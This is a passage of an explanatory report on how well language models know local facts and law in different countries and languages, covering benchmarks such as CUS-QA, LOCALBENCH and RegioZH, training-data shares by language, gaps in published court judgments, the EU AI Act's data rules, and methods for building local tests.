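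When a model confuses two things with the same name, adding a detail to the question may help, but a model that invents a founder needs a source it can look up. Some questions are themselves ambiguous, such as the CUS-QA item that asks for the colours of the football club Nyva, when Ternopil and Vinnytsia each have a club of that name.

### A quiz by Czechs, Slovaks and Ukrainians

Twenty-six native speakers wrote the CUS-QA questions. Each writer started from random pages of the local Wikipedia and looked for facts that are common knowledge at home but little known abroad. As a rough guide, at least 10,000 people should know the fact. The researchers removed 22% of the questions because the fact was too famous, too obscure or wrong, or the wording was unclear. That left 2,807 text questions and 1,097 questions about pictures. One question is which line of the Prague metro is the oldest (line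 C).

University students living in the Czech Republic wrote all the questions, so the quiz reflects what they believe their compatriots know. Libovický and colleagues report no scores for ordinary Czechs, Slovaks or Ukrainians, so it is hard to judge how bad a score of 60% is.

Models had to write their own answers. Under the strictest human grading, an answer had to be correct, free of false additions, relevant and in proper language, and two graders had to agree. On text questions, the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 40% and 53%, depending on the country and the question's language. On picture questions, the best open model never reached 30%.

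Commercial models do much better on the text questions, as these scores show. Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, in Czech | 83.1% | 78.0% | 60.0% | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| Czechia, in English | 80.7% | 75.8% | 63.1% | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | 73.3% | 64.2% | 47.7% | 19.6% | 14.4% |
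| Slovakia, in English | 70.2% | 61.3% | 48.3% | 25.6% | 22.3% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 73.2% | 68.9% | 52.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% |
| Ukraine, in English | 72.2% | 63.0% | 54.9% | 34.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better still. It scored only 36% to 47% on questions with pictures. Some failures on these questions don't show ignorance, because models often refused to identify faces in the Czech and Slovak photographs, even those of public figures.

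### When English works better than the local language

The three Llama and Mistral models scored higher in English than in the local language for all three countries, while GPT-5 and Gemini did the opposite. A model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in Slovak has learned the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked in Slovak. Translating the question into English first could help such a model, and training it on more Slovak text about Slovakia may not be the most useful fix.

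Libovický and colleagues tested this more directly by translating each question into the other languages. Llama 3.3 70B answered 57.5% of the questions about Czechia correctly in Czech, 56.2% in English and 52.3% in Slovak, but 30.0% in Ukrainian. On the questions about Ukraine, it scored 54.5% in Ukrainian and 40.8% in Czech. The model evidently knows many Czech facts that it can't retrieve as well in Ukrainian, so a test in Ukrainian would miss them. Part of the drop may come from the change of alphabet, because the model has to spell Czech names in Cyrillic and the grader has to recognize them.

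However, the English advantage is smaller than it looks, because the AI grader accepted too many wrong answers in English. On the questions about Czechia, it accepted 8 wrong answers per 100 in English and 2 per 100 in Czech. Across the models that people also graded, the human graders accepted an average of 37% of answers in Czech and 35% in English. The AI grader reversed the order, accepting 36% in Czech and 38% in English. For Llama 3.3 70B, the human graders found more correct answers in the local language for all three countries. Grader error is less likely to explain all of the six- to eight-point gaps for the smallest models.

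A Slovak office could ask its model each question in both languages to find out whether the model lacks a fact or only fails to retrieve it, but people would need to check the grades.

### County facts in the United States

Poor scores on Slovak facts could simply reflect a shortage of Slovak text. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests local knowledge in English about the United States, the language and country that models handle best. Its 14,782 questions cover 526 American counties. Of these questions, 6,120 come from official statistics, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote the rest from local news and Reddit, a discussion site with forums for many towns. One question asks which fungus linked to bird droppings worried health officials in Honolulu.

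The best score on questions without a numerical answer was 56.8%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. On numerical questions, where answers within 2% of the true figure counted as correct, the best was 15.5%, from GPT-4.1 with search. Without search, the top scores were 52.5% and 12.8%. Good results on English-language tests about the United States don't guarantee good local knowledge of other countries.

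The numerical result matters less for everyday use, because few residents could say what share of their county's cropland was fertilized in 2022, let alone to within 2%. The questions from news and Reddit are closer to what people ask, though many are about a single event in a single month.

Gao and colleagues blame the design of current models, partly because size made little difference within the Qwen family. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 27.3% on the non-numerical questions, and one with 14 billion scored 27.5%. But a model of any design will do poorly on facts that its training data barely contains, and the study didn't vary design and training data separately.

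### One written language, five places

RegioZH allows a similar comparison across borders for Chinese. Writers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore wrote its 2,607 questions about local expressions and the customs behind them, so it tests everyday usage more than history or geography. A question can have several right options, and the model must pick exactly the right set. With three options there are seven possible sets, so guessing would score about 14%.

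| | Mainland | Taiwan | Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 85.6% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0% | 77.6% | 61.5% | 71.9% | 57.7% |
| SEA-LION 27B | 67.7% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 61.5% | 36.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1% | 60.9% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 31.5% |

The models' average score is 29 points lower for Singapore than for Taiwan, but the human score is only 4 points lower, so harder questions are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The models also did slightly better on average on Taiwan than on mainland China, so the results don't simply reflect an advantage on mainland questions.

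Rankings also change between places. DeepSeek beats GPT-5.1 by 19 points in Hong Kong but loses to it by 15 in Singapore, and both gaps are far beyond the margins of error. A buyer in Singapore who relied on a good score for "Chinese" could easily pick the weaker model. SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asia, has no advantage in Singapore.

The Hong Kong figures are hard to interpret because writers there used mostly Cantonese, which differs from standard written Chinese in vocabulary and grammar. SEA-LION scored 8.5%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests trouble reading the questions or answering in the required format, more than a lack of knowledge about Hong Kong.

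Missing vocabulary seems to be a large part of the problem for Singapore. When the Chinese model GLM-4 got a Singaporean question wrong, it could explain the local terms correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 59% for Taiwanese questions. It was also overconfident on the Singaporean questions, with an average gap of 66 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, so an office couldn't use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

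Telling a model to act as an expert raised scores in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region that Zheng and colleagues tried, but the largest average gain was less than four points. Models did better on law, health care and government services than on food, education or transport. Official vocabulary is probably more uniform and better documented than everyday words, so a model that does well on legal terms may not do as well on a client's own description of her problem.

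### How the choice of questions can create or hide a gap

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, July 2026) reports results for 30 open models on 8,640 four-option French quiz questions from a public website for quiz players. A language model labelled each question with the continent it mainly concerns, and a check of 100 labels found that 92 were correct.

| Where the developers are | Africa (341 questions) | North America (1,955) | Asia (690) | Europe (4,288) |
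|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 57% | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| Asia | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| North America | 61% | 61% | 59% | 53% |

All but one of the 30 models scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe, and the Italian model Minerva scored only a point lower. European models were no better at European questions than at others. But all the models answered the same 341 questions about Africa, so they could have scored higher because those questions were unusually easy.

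The topics explain much of the pattern. The African questions cover topics such as Ancient Egypt and famous cities, which encyclopedias describe at length, while the European ones cover topics such as French cheeses, Belgian beers and largely forgotten comedians. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, in India, but none gave the right colour for the label on Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer.

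Differences in the mix of topics can create a large gap between regions' scores. Averaged over all regions, the models got 69% of the history questions right and 47% of the food questions. Suppose a model has those scores for both region A and region B. If the test for A is 80% history and 20% food, the model scores 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 47 = 64.6%. If the mix for B is the reverse, it scores 51.4%. The scores differ by 13 points although the model knows both regions equally well.

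The same mix can hide a real gap. If the model were 10 points worse on everything about A, it would score 54.6% on A, which is still higher than its score on B.

People and models found different topics difficult. Mosolova and Seddah had five French-speaking colleagues answer questions on the six topics that were hardest for the models, including French cheeses and the humorist Jean-Marie Bigard. The colleagues did better than the models, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions meant for beginners. On the six topics that were easiest for the models, including world cities and Alan Turing, the models did better. Five colleagues are too few for a reliable human score, but the results suggest that a test-writer can't judge what a model will find easy from what French people find easy.

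Other tests show the more familiar regional pattern. On *ListQA* (2026), which uses lists of facts from Wikipedia, models do worst on Africa and Asia. Questions about North America make up 78% of the test, so weak results on Africa and Asia hardly affect the overall score. *TiEBe* (2025), with more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, also found large regional gaps in every model tested. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

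Comparisons between two regions should match the topics and the obscurity of the facts, or at least report each topic separately. A single score for "Africa" can depend more on what share of the questions is about the pharaohs than on how accurately the model answers questions about Kenya.

### Earlier tests with the same questions for every region

One way to match topics is to ask the same question about each country. WorldBench did this in 2024 with 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. Moayeri and colleagues measured the error as the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. If the true population is 10 million and the model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2.

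Across 20 models from 2023, the average error was 0.316 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. Every model showed regional gaps.

The same question may be easier for some countries than for others. One of the statistics is the share of people with access to electricity, which is about 100% in every rich country. A model that always answered "100%" would score much better on Norway than on Chad. But Moayeri and colleagues found similar gaps when they examined the statistics one by one, so this can't fully explain them.

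*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), tests knowledge of world history with questions made from 36,000 entries in the Seshat databank, covering more than 600 past societies. Historians and research assistants have been building Seshat since 2011. The model must say whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a society, and whether historians have direct evidence for the answer or have inferred it.

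GPT-4 Turbo came first of seven models on the Seshat history questions with 46%, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 95.8% on MMLU's high-school world history questions, which also have four options. School history covers famous events and leans towards the West, so the high MMLU score was a poor guide to the harder test. Seshat is also stricter than school exams, because a model that correctly answers that a society had writing still loses the point if it labels inferred evidence as direct.

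The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, although Hauser and colleagues describe the regional differences as fairly small. Most of Seshat's sources are in English, so its answer key may be less complete for some regions. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a comparison of five history tests, reports that scores fall sharply when the questions move from Western to global topics, and again when models must write their answers instead of choosing from a list.

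These figures are too old to describe current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* entry in a database of test results lists seven models, led by Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo at about 53%. The 53% is plain accuracy, while the 46% gives equal weight to each of the four possible answers. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found that researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on history. WorldBench's results are also old, covering models from 2023. A newer Polish test, *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), uses open-ended questions from the national school-leaving exam in history and compares models with human results, which makes its scores easier to interpret.

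### What web search adds

Search often narrows the gap, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't reliably close it.

| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, in Slovak | Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 71.2% |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 76.9% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% |
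| US counties, non-numerical | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| US counties, non-numerical | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% |
| US counties, numerical | GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 15.5% |

The Slovak results are close to a best case for search. Libovický and colleagues searched a copy of the local Wikipedia, which was also the source of every answer, and gave the model the three most relevant passages. A small model with these passages nearly matched GPT-5 answering from memory. The Slovak Wikipedia is fairly small and its articles are short, which probably made the right passage easier to find. The gain was much smaller for Ukraine. When the questions about Ukraine were in English, search lowered Llama 3.3's score from 54.3% to 51.2%, because models often replied in Ukrainian after reading Ukrainian passages.

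Some of the trivia gains may come from searches that return the quiz itself, because its questions and answers are on a public website.

In the American counties, the facts were often in small newspapers or forum threads that search engines cover poorly. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on non-numerical questions by 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. With search, GPT-4.1's score on the same questions fell by more than 11 points. It still answered 93% of them, so declining to answer can explain only part of the drop.

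An office that plans to rely on search should therefore run its local questions with search on and off, and save the pages the search returns. If the right page is missing, the office can add its own list of local facts or use a different search tool. If the page is there and the answer is still wrong, a better search tool won't help.

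## Finding where local data are missing

A search tool can only return pages that are online, and a model can only learn from text that its developer collected. If a country's statutes, judgments and local news are scarce both online and in the training text, the model will probably make more mistakes about that country. This shortage is called missing training data. Missing test data means that nobody has a set of local questions with checked answers, so nobody can tell whether the model makes many mistakes or hardly any.

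Missing text and missing checked answers need different work. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) recommends collecting text where it is missing, writing checked answers where those are missing, and negotiating licences where the material exists but nobody can use it. Persian, for example, has a large amount of text. In July 2026 it accounted for 0.70% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers train on, and one Persian corpus alone contains 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Persian also has tests of grammar, sentiment and general knowledge, but much less labelled material for specialist fields. A model can therefore write fluent Persian even though nobody has a good way to check how it handles a medical record.

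### What each combination of gaps justifies

| | A local test exists | No local test exists |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of local text | The score measures ability on that kind of task. A low score suggests a cause other than a shortage of text. | The model had the chance to learn. Nobody knows whether it did. |
| Little local text | The score still counts. A high one shows that the model coped without much local text. | Mistakes are more likely than elsewhere, but nobody knows how many there are. |

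American law has plenty of text and several tests, yet the best model scored only about 75% on American immigration questions. The harder format is a more likely reason than a shortage of legal text.

There is little text in Basque, but a Basque quiz made it possible to measure how far a large Llama model fell behind on local questions, and how much of that loss further training on Basque text recovered.

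Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, describes a private collection containing 134 million Ukrainian court decisions, and says that no legal benchmark covered Ukrainian before his own. The existence of this much text does not show that models know Ukrainian law well. A developer may never have collected those decisions, and a model that has memorized judgments can still give poor advice. Similarly, the small Taiwanese model that predicted prison terms best came last on the essays.

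Scarce text is a fair reason to expect a model to make more mistakes, but it isn't enough to estimate how many. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, handled EU judgments about as well in Maltese as in English, although there is little Maltese on the web. Where tests are lacking as well as text, people tend to assume that the model fails.

The lack of a test in a country is not evidence that a model does well or badly there, because the test would be missing either way. A supplier who writes that it knows of no problems with its product in Austria may never have looked for any. A buyer can still estimate performance from scores in similar countries, but should treat the result as a guess with a wide margin of error.

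### How much text each language has

Developers of commercial models rarely publish what they trained on, so the best evidence comes from open collections. *mT5* (2020) introduced mC4, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens of web text. Ukrainian accounts for 41 billion of them, or 0.65%, slightly more than the 0.5% Ovcharov gives. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) compares its own collection with MADLAD-400 and FineWeb, and *MrBERT* (2026) lists the training text of one recent model.

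| Collection | Ukrainian tokens | Ukrainian share of the whole | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 41 billion | 0.65% | 43% |
| MADLAD-400 | 31 billion | 0.70% | 38% |
| FineWeb | 49 billion | 0.22% | 78% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 81 billion | 0.28% | 55% |
| MrBERT's training text | 57 billion | 0.93% | 67% |

A small share of a dataset doesn't necessarily mean a small amount of text. Oepen and colleagues list Ukrainian at 0.60% of the non-English part of HPLT 3.0. Counted in the same way, HPLT 3.0 has more than twice as much Ukrainian as MADLAD-400, but Ukrainian's share of all the text is less than half as large because the English part grew faster. Some of that English is repeated, because the team removed near-identical pages across the whole collection for most languages but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese. Ukrainian speakers are only about half a percent of the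 world's population, so the language is not especially short of text for its number of speakers.

A language's share of the collection also differs from its share of what the model reads. The developers of mT5 deliberately drew on small languages more often, using this rule:

training share of a language ∝ (number of its pages)^0.3

English has 79 times as many pages as Ukrainian in mC4, but only about 3.7 times the share of the model's training text (5.67% against 1.54%), because training sampled each language in proportion to its page count raised to the power of 0.3. Repeating the same Ukrainian pages in training may improve a model's Ukrainian, but it adds no facts that the pages lack.

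The content of the pages matters as much as their number. Fluent readers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that roughly two thirds to three quarters of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. A model trained on them would probably learn more about Serbia's courts than Bosnia's. In up to 25 of the smaller languages, many of them African, more than half the documents come from biblical websites, from which a model can learn grammar but not local laws such as those on tenancy.

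Machine translation adds much more text in a language than information about the places where it is spoken. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from the same 155 million English documents. This gives a language such as Estonian a great deal of new text, but the English documents are unlikely to contain much about Estonia's district courts. A developer could therefore truthfully report a large increase in Estonian training data even if the model learned almost nothing new about Estonian law.

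### Why the supply of text doesn't follow population

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column gives the ratio of the two shares.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
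| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Wealth, early internet access and the language people use for official writing probably explain much of this gap. A Kenyan may speak Swahili or Kikuyu at home, but Kenya's higher courts write their judgments in English. Some writing also never reaches the archives because people post it inside apps that web crawlers can't enter, which may partly explain the low Chinese figure.

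In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the language models developers had shared on the website Hugging Face. The number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models between languages. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. The languages with the most models are nearly all official languages of states or international bodies, and Occhini and colleagues attribute the strong position of small European languages to EU support for minority languages. The count reflects developers' effort rather than the quality of the models or the amount of text in each language, but it suggests that institutional support affects this effort more than the number of speakers does.

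Language totals also don't show differences between countries that share a language. Germans outnumber Austrians by about nine to one, so most German-language web pages are likely to concern Germany. A ministry in Vienna can conclude from the 5.7% figure that models have been trained on a lot of German text, but it can conclude very little about whether that text included Austrian law.

### Legal text by country

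In *MultiLegalPile*, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) give the fullest public count of legal text by country. They searched mC4 for legal references such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8" and found that only about one page in a thousand contained legal text. They then added EU legislation, an existing collection called Pile of Law, and 24.2 billion words from national sources. Pile of Law, which is 99% American, has 43.4 billion words, almost twice as many as all the national sources combined.

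More than half of the national text is from Brazil. The rest shows how little a language label reveals about the law underneath.

| Language | Words from national sources | Countries that supply them | What the national sources lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 12.6 billion | Brazil | Portugal |
| German | 2.3 billion | Germany, Switzerland | Austria |
| French | 1.8 billion | France, Belgium, Switzerland, Luxembourg | French legislation |
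| Italian | 0.95 billion | Switzerland | Italy |
| Dutch | 0.55 billion | Belgium | The Netherlands |
| Polish | 0.3 billion | Poland | Polish judgments |

A company could truthfully advertise a model trained on this collection as knowing Italian legal language, even though all the Italian-language text from national sources is Swiss. The gaps don't prove that Italy publishes nothing, because Niklaus and colleagues took suitable sources as they found them and don't claim to be complete. Some of Italy's law may also be among the web pages.

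Newer collections also have gaps. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes almost 6.8 million American court cases and 57,000 EU legislative documents. Ovcharov's collection had 165 million court decisions from 20 countries and territories in August 2026, and 81% of them were Ukrainian. A country can supply well under 1% of the web but most of the judgments in a legal collection, so researchers have to check the coverage of legal text separately for each country.

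Test data have the same kind of gap. For *LEXTREME*, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues searched papers from 2010 to 2022 and found 108 that might contain legal datasets. They kept 11 datasets, leaving out any that lacked a public licence or weren't in a European language. These cover all 24 official EU languages, but for 14 of them, including Spanish, Swedish and Czech, the only material is EU legislation. A model could therefore do well on the Swedish part without knowing any law that the Swedish parliament made on its own.

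### Why legal text is missing

Courts in many countries don't publish most of their judgments, and they don't choose the published ones at random. In *The Blank Sheet*, Engel (2025) studied 8,888 rulings of Germany's Constitutional Court. The court gives no written reasons for more than 90% of its rulings, and it doesn't publish those. Some types of case are more likely than others to get a reasoned, published ruling. A model trained on the published rulings would learn from the cases that the judges thought worth explaining, and from hardly any of the routine refusals.

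The countries below differ widely in what they make available, though their figures measure different things.

| Country | What the public can get | Figure | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Decisions in an official open register | 134 million in one private collection | Includes procedural orders, and is a count rather than a share |
| Germany | Decisions of the federal courts and some states, others on request | 0.5% of all decisions published, in a 1993 study | More than 30 years old |
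| Japan | Some civil rulings, in law journals | About 200,000 civil rulings a year | The total issued, not the number published |

The German percentage comes from Reitmaier (2015), in *Practicing Open Data*, and the Japanese total from The Japan Times (2024). These numbers don't yield three comparable publication rates. The contrast within Ovcharov's collection is easier to interpret, because one team gathered all of it. The collection has 0.72 million decisions from France and nearly 190 times as many from Ukraine, although France has more people.

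Japan is changing how it provides civil court information. Under the *Act to Promote the Utilization of Electronic Civil Court Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), designated bodies will process this information and provide it to others. Under the plan The Japan Times described, a designated body would remove names, birth dates and parts of addresses, and charge lawyers and researchers a fee. Civil cases became fully digital on May 21, 2026, but Adnkronos' *Japan Civil Suit Procedures to Go Fully Digital May 21* (2026) described the judgment database as still to be created. Models on sale today were probably trained on only a small and unusual part of Japan's civil judgments.

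Cost keeps some legal material out of datasets even though it is public in principle. According to Engstingen's *Request judgement*, a municipal guide, each decision from a court in the German state of Baden-Württemberg costs €16, so a thousand of them for a test would cost €16,000. The courts send older decisions by post or fax, so someone would also have to scan them and correct the errors. Open Legal Data, a German project, complains that judgments are scattered across the internet or locked in expensive commercial databases. Bitkom's *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026) says that Germany has no free, uniform digital source for all the law in force, and that some towns still announce their bylaws in printed gazettes. The answer to a tenant's question about parking or rubbish may therefore depend on a local rule that is not in any model's training data.

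Privacy rules slow publication because courts have to remove personal details first. When a German court failed to do this properly, the person concerned sued openJur, a free database that had copied the judgment. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports that the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for openJur, at least where the purpose is journalistic. A company that copies judgments to train a model may not be able to rely on that ruling. Anonymization can also spoil a test question, because the court may have removed a street name that determined which local rule applied.

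Sometimes the text is available but lacks the details needed for a test. A court register may have fields for the subject and outcome of each case, which researchers can use as answers to test questions. Ovcharov left Germany out of his benchmark because the subject field was empty, and Latvia because its register lacked both subjects and outcomes. A developer could still train on these judgments, but to build a test from them, they would have to pay lawyers to read the cases and supply the answers.

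Old law causes the opposite problem, because there is too much of it. The American cases in *Common Corpus* run from 1658 to 2020. *HUKUKBERT* (2026), a model for Turkish law, drew on a government source that holds both repealed and current regulations. Such text is useful for learning how lawyers write, but a country that has just reformed its tenancy law may have thousands of pages on the old rule and a few dozen on the new one. Its total word count would then greatly overstate how much data it has for answering a tenant's question today.

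### Defining what a test should represent

People often call a dataset representative without saying what it represents. The claim only makes sense in relation to a sampling frame, the full list of cases from which someone draws the test. "Austrian law" is too vague to serve as one. "Every tenancy enquiry that reached our Vienna office in 2026" would do, because the office could number the enquiries and pick 400 at random. A frame for court cases has to specify:

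- the courts and their level, from first instance to supreme court
- the regions, including rural ones
- the languages, and whether lawyers or laypeople wrote the text
- the years, with a cut-off at any major reform
- the users, since a judge and a tenant ask about the same dispute differently

Legal collections tend to overrepresent the higher courts, which most people with a legal problem never reach. In *HUKUKBERT*, 16.2 of 27 gigabytes come from Turkey's Supreme Court of Appeals and 1.9 from its regional appeal courts. The Swiss judgments in *LEXTREME* all come from the Federal Supreme Court, and the Brazilian ones used for predicting outcomes all come from one state's supreme court.

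Suppose a model gets 90% of supreme court cases right and 60% of first-instance cases. A test with 80% supreme court cases gives it 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If only 10% of the real caseload comes from the supreme court, the model gets 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63% of that caseload right. Only the mix has changed, as in the earlier example of history and food questions. In general, the score for a caseload is

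*A* = Σ *w*ₖ × *a*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the share of the caseload in group *k* and *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy on that group. Anyone who knows the real shares can recalculate a published score this way, provided the developer reports each group separately.

The mix of cases can also change how models rank. A second model that gets 80% of supreme court cases and 70% of first-instance cases right would score 78% on the test, 6 points behind the first model. On the real caseload it would score 71%, 8 points ahead, so a court administration that chose by test score would buy the model that is less accurate on its own cases.

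The 30-point gap in the example is invented, and is larger than the gaps Ovcharov measured between levels of court. Models predicting the outcomes of French cases did about 14 points worse on cases from courts of appeal than on those from the top civil and criminal court. Models sorting Lithuanian cases by type did about 6 points better on appeal cases than on first-instance ones. A buyer therefore can't assume that scores drop by a fixed amount for lower courts, and has to measure the difference.

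Reweighting also makes the result less precise. If the test has 400 cases, 320 from the supreme court and 80 from first-instance courts, the 84% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The recalculated 63% has a margin of about 10 points, because the 80 first-instance cases carry nine tenths of the weight. A test of the same size with 40 supreme court cases and 360 first-instance cases would reduce that margin to under 5 points.

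No formula can make up for a group the test leaves out. If the test contained only supreme court cases, the model's accuracy on the real caseload could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Reweighting by court also can't correct for a court's choice of which judgments to publish. An office that advises the public can avoid both problems by drawing the test from its own files, with the clients' permission and the names removed.

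### What EU law requires of local data

The EU's AI Act (2024) will legally require some developers to consider such gaps. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting counts as meeting the geographical requirement.

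The natural reading of the Act is that testing a research tool for an Austrian court only on German or American law isn't enough. But the Act doesn't set a number of questions or define what they must be drawn from, so a developer could meet the wording by testing only on supreme court cases, unless the buyer or a regulator objects.

The Act's entry for courts covers tools that judges, or people acting for them, use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar tools for settling disputes out of court. It doesn't cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, and the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. The entry also doesn't cover a chatbot that a charity offers to tenants, though a wrong answer may do the tenant just as much harm.

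These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this group of systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until then, a court in the EU that wants evidence from local data has to ask for it in the contract.

### Whether better models make local text unnecessary

A developer could object that much of this will soon stop mattering. The leading foreign models beat Korean ones on tests in Korean, and general-purpose models passed Taiwan's bar exam without special training. A small model with access to Slovak Wikipedia nearly matched GPT-5 answering from memory. Search across languages may improve too. *LEMUR* (2026) turned the official PDFs of EU legislation into a collection for training search tools to take a question in one language and find the right provision in another. A model that reads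 well may not need to have memorized Austrian law if a search tool can find the statute.

The older evidence for training on local legal text is also weaker than it looks. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on their legal collection, and one of them raised the best score for predicting Brazilian judgments from 63.5 to 72.4. That model could read much longer documents than the others, and reading the whole case probably mattered more than having seen other Brazilian cases, though the researchers suggest that the large amount of Brazilian case law may have helped. Two versions trained on the same collection could read only short passages, and they scored 62.5 and 63.3, no better than the best general model. These were small models from 2023 that can sort documents but not write answers, so their scores are weak evidence about whether such training helps current chatbots.

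The objection is strongest for statutes that a government publishes in full. It is much weaker for judgments that no court has released and bylaws that exist only on paper, because search tools can't find them and training corpora can't include them. Search can also fail when the facts are online, as GPT-4.1's lower score on the American county questions showed.

Even if the objection is right for Austria, somebody has to show it with Austrian questions. Testing takes far less work than filling the gap in training data, because a test needs a few hundred checked questions, while a corpus needs hundreds of millions of words. The Vienna ministry could run the questions with search on, with search off, and with the correct provision pasted in. If the model does as well with search off and no provision as it does with the provision, more Austrian training text would add little for those questions.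 If it gives wrong answers even with the provision, it can't apply the rule, and a larger collection of statutes is unlikely to fix that.

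## Building a local test: translate, adapt or write anew

To get its few hundred questions, the ministry in Vienna can translate a foreign test, adapt one by replacing the foreign names, units and institutions, or have local people write new questions. Translation is the most common method. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a survey of multilingual tests, classes 56% of their content as translated from English, 36% as native and 8% as partly adapted.

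| | Cost | What it can measure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lowest, especially by machine | Whether a model does the same task as well in the local language as in English | The content stays foreign, and translation errors turn right answers into wrong ones |
| Adaptation | Moderate, because someone must review every question | The same task in a setting local users recognize | The changes can make a question easier or harder, and most of the content may stay foreign |
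| New writing | Highest, because it needs writers and reviewers | Local law and local facts | Scores have no direct counterpart abroad, and the choice of topics affects the result |

Translation hardly works for questions about law, because the answers still come from the foreign law. To adapt such a question for Austria, a lawyer has to work out the answer again under Austrian law, which may take nearly as much work as writing a new question. Translation and adaptation are more useful for testing language, reasoning and general knowledge.

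### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) directly compared newly written questions with translated ones. They commissioned 500 questions in each of 31 languages, on topics that speakers of the language know and outsiders mostly don't. Human translators and Google Translate then each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions in those languages into English.

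The topics came from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown abroad) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube), and the researchers dropped those rated above 3. Native speakers wrote questions that each had one short answer, and reviewers from a second company checked them. Two more people then answered every question. The researchers dropped a question if either person thought the answer key was wrong, or gave a different answer because the question was ambiguous.

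They tested 11 models on half of the questions. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Average score | Gap between best and worst language | Gain from asking in the local language instead of English | Right in both languages, as a share of right in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 points | 6.1 points | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 points | 6.4 points | 46% |
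| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 points | 3.1 points | 45% |
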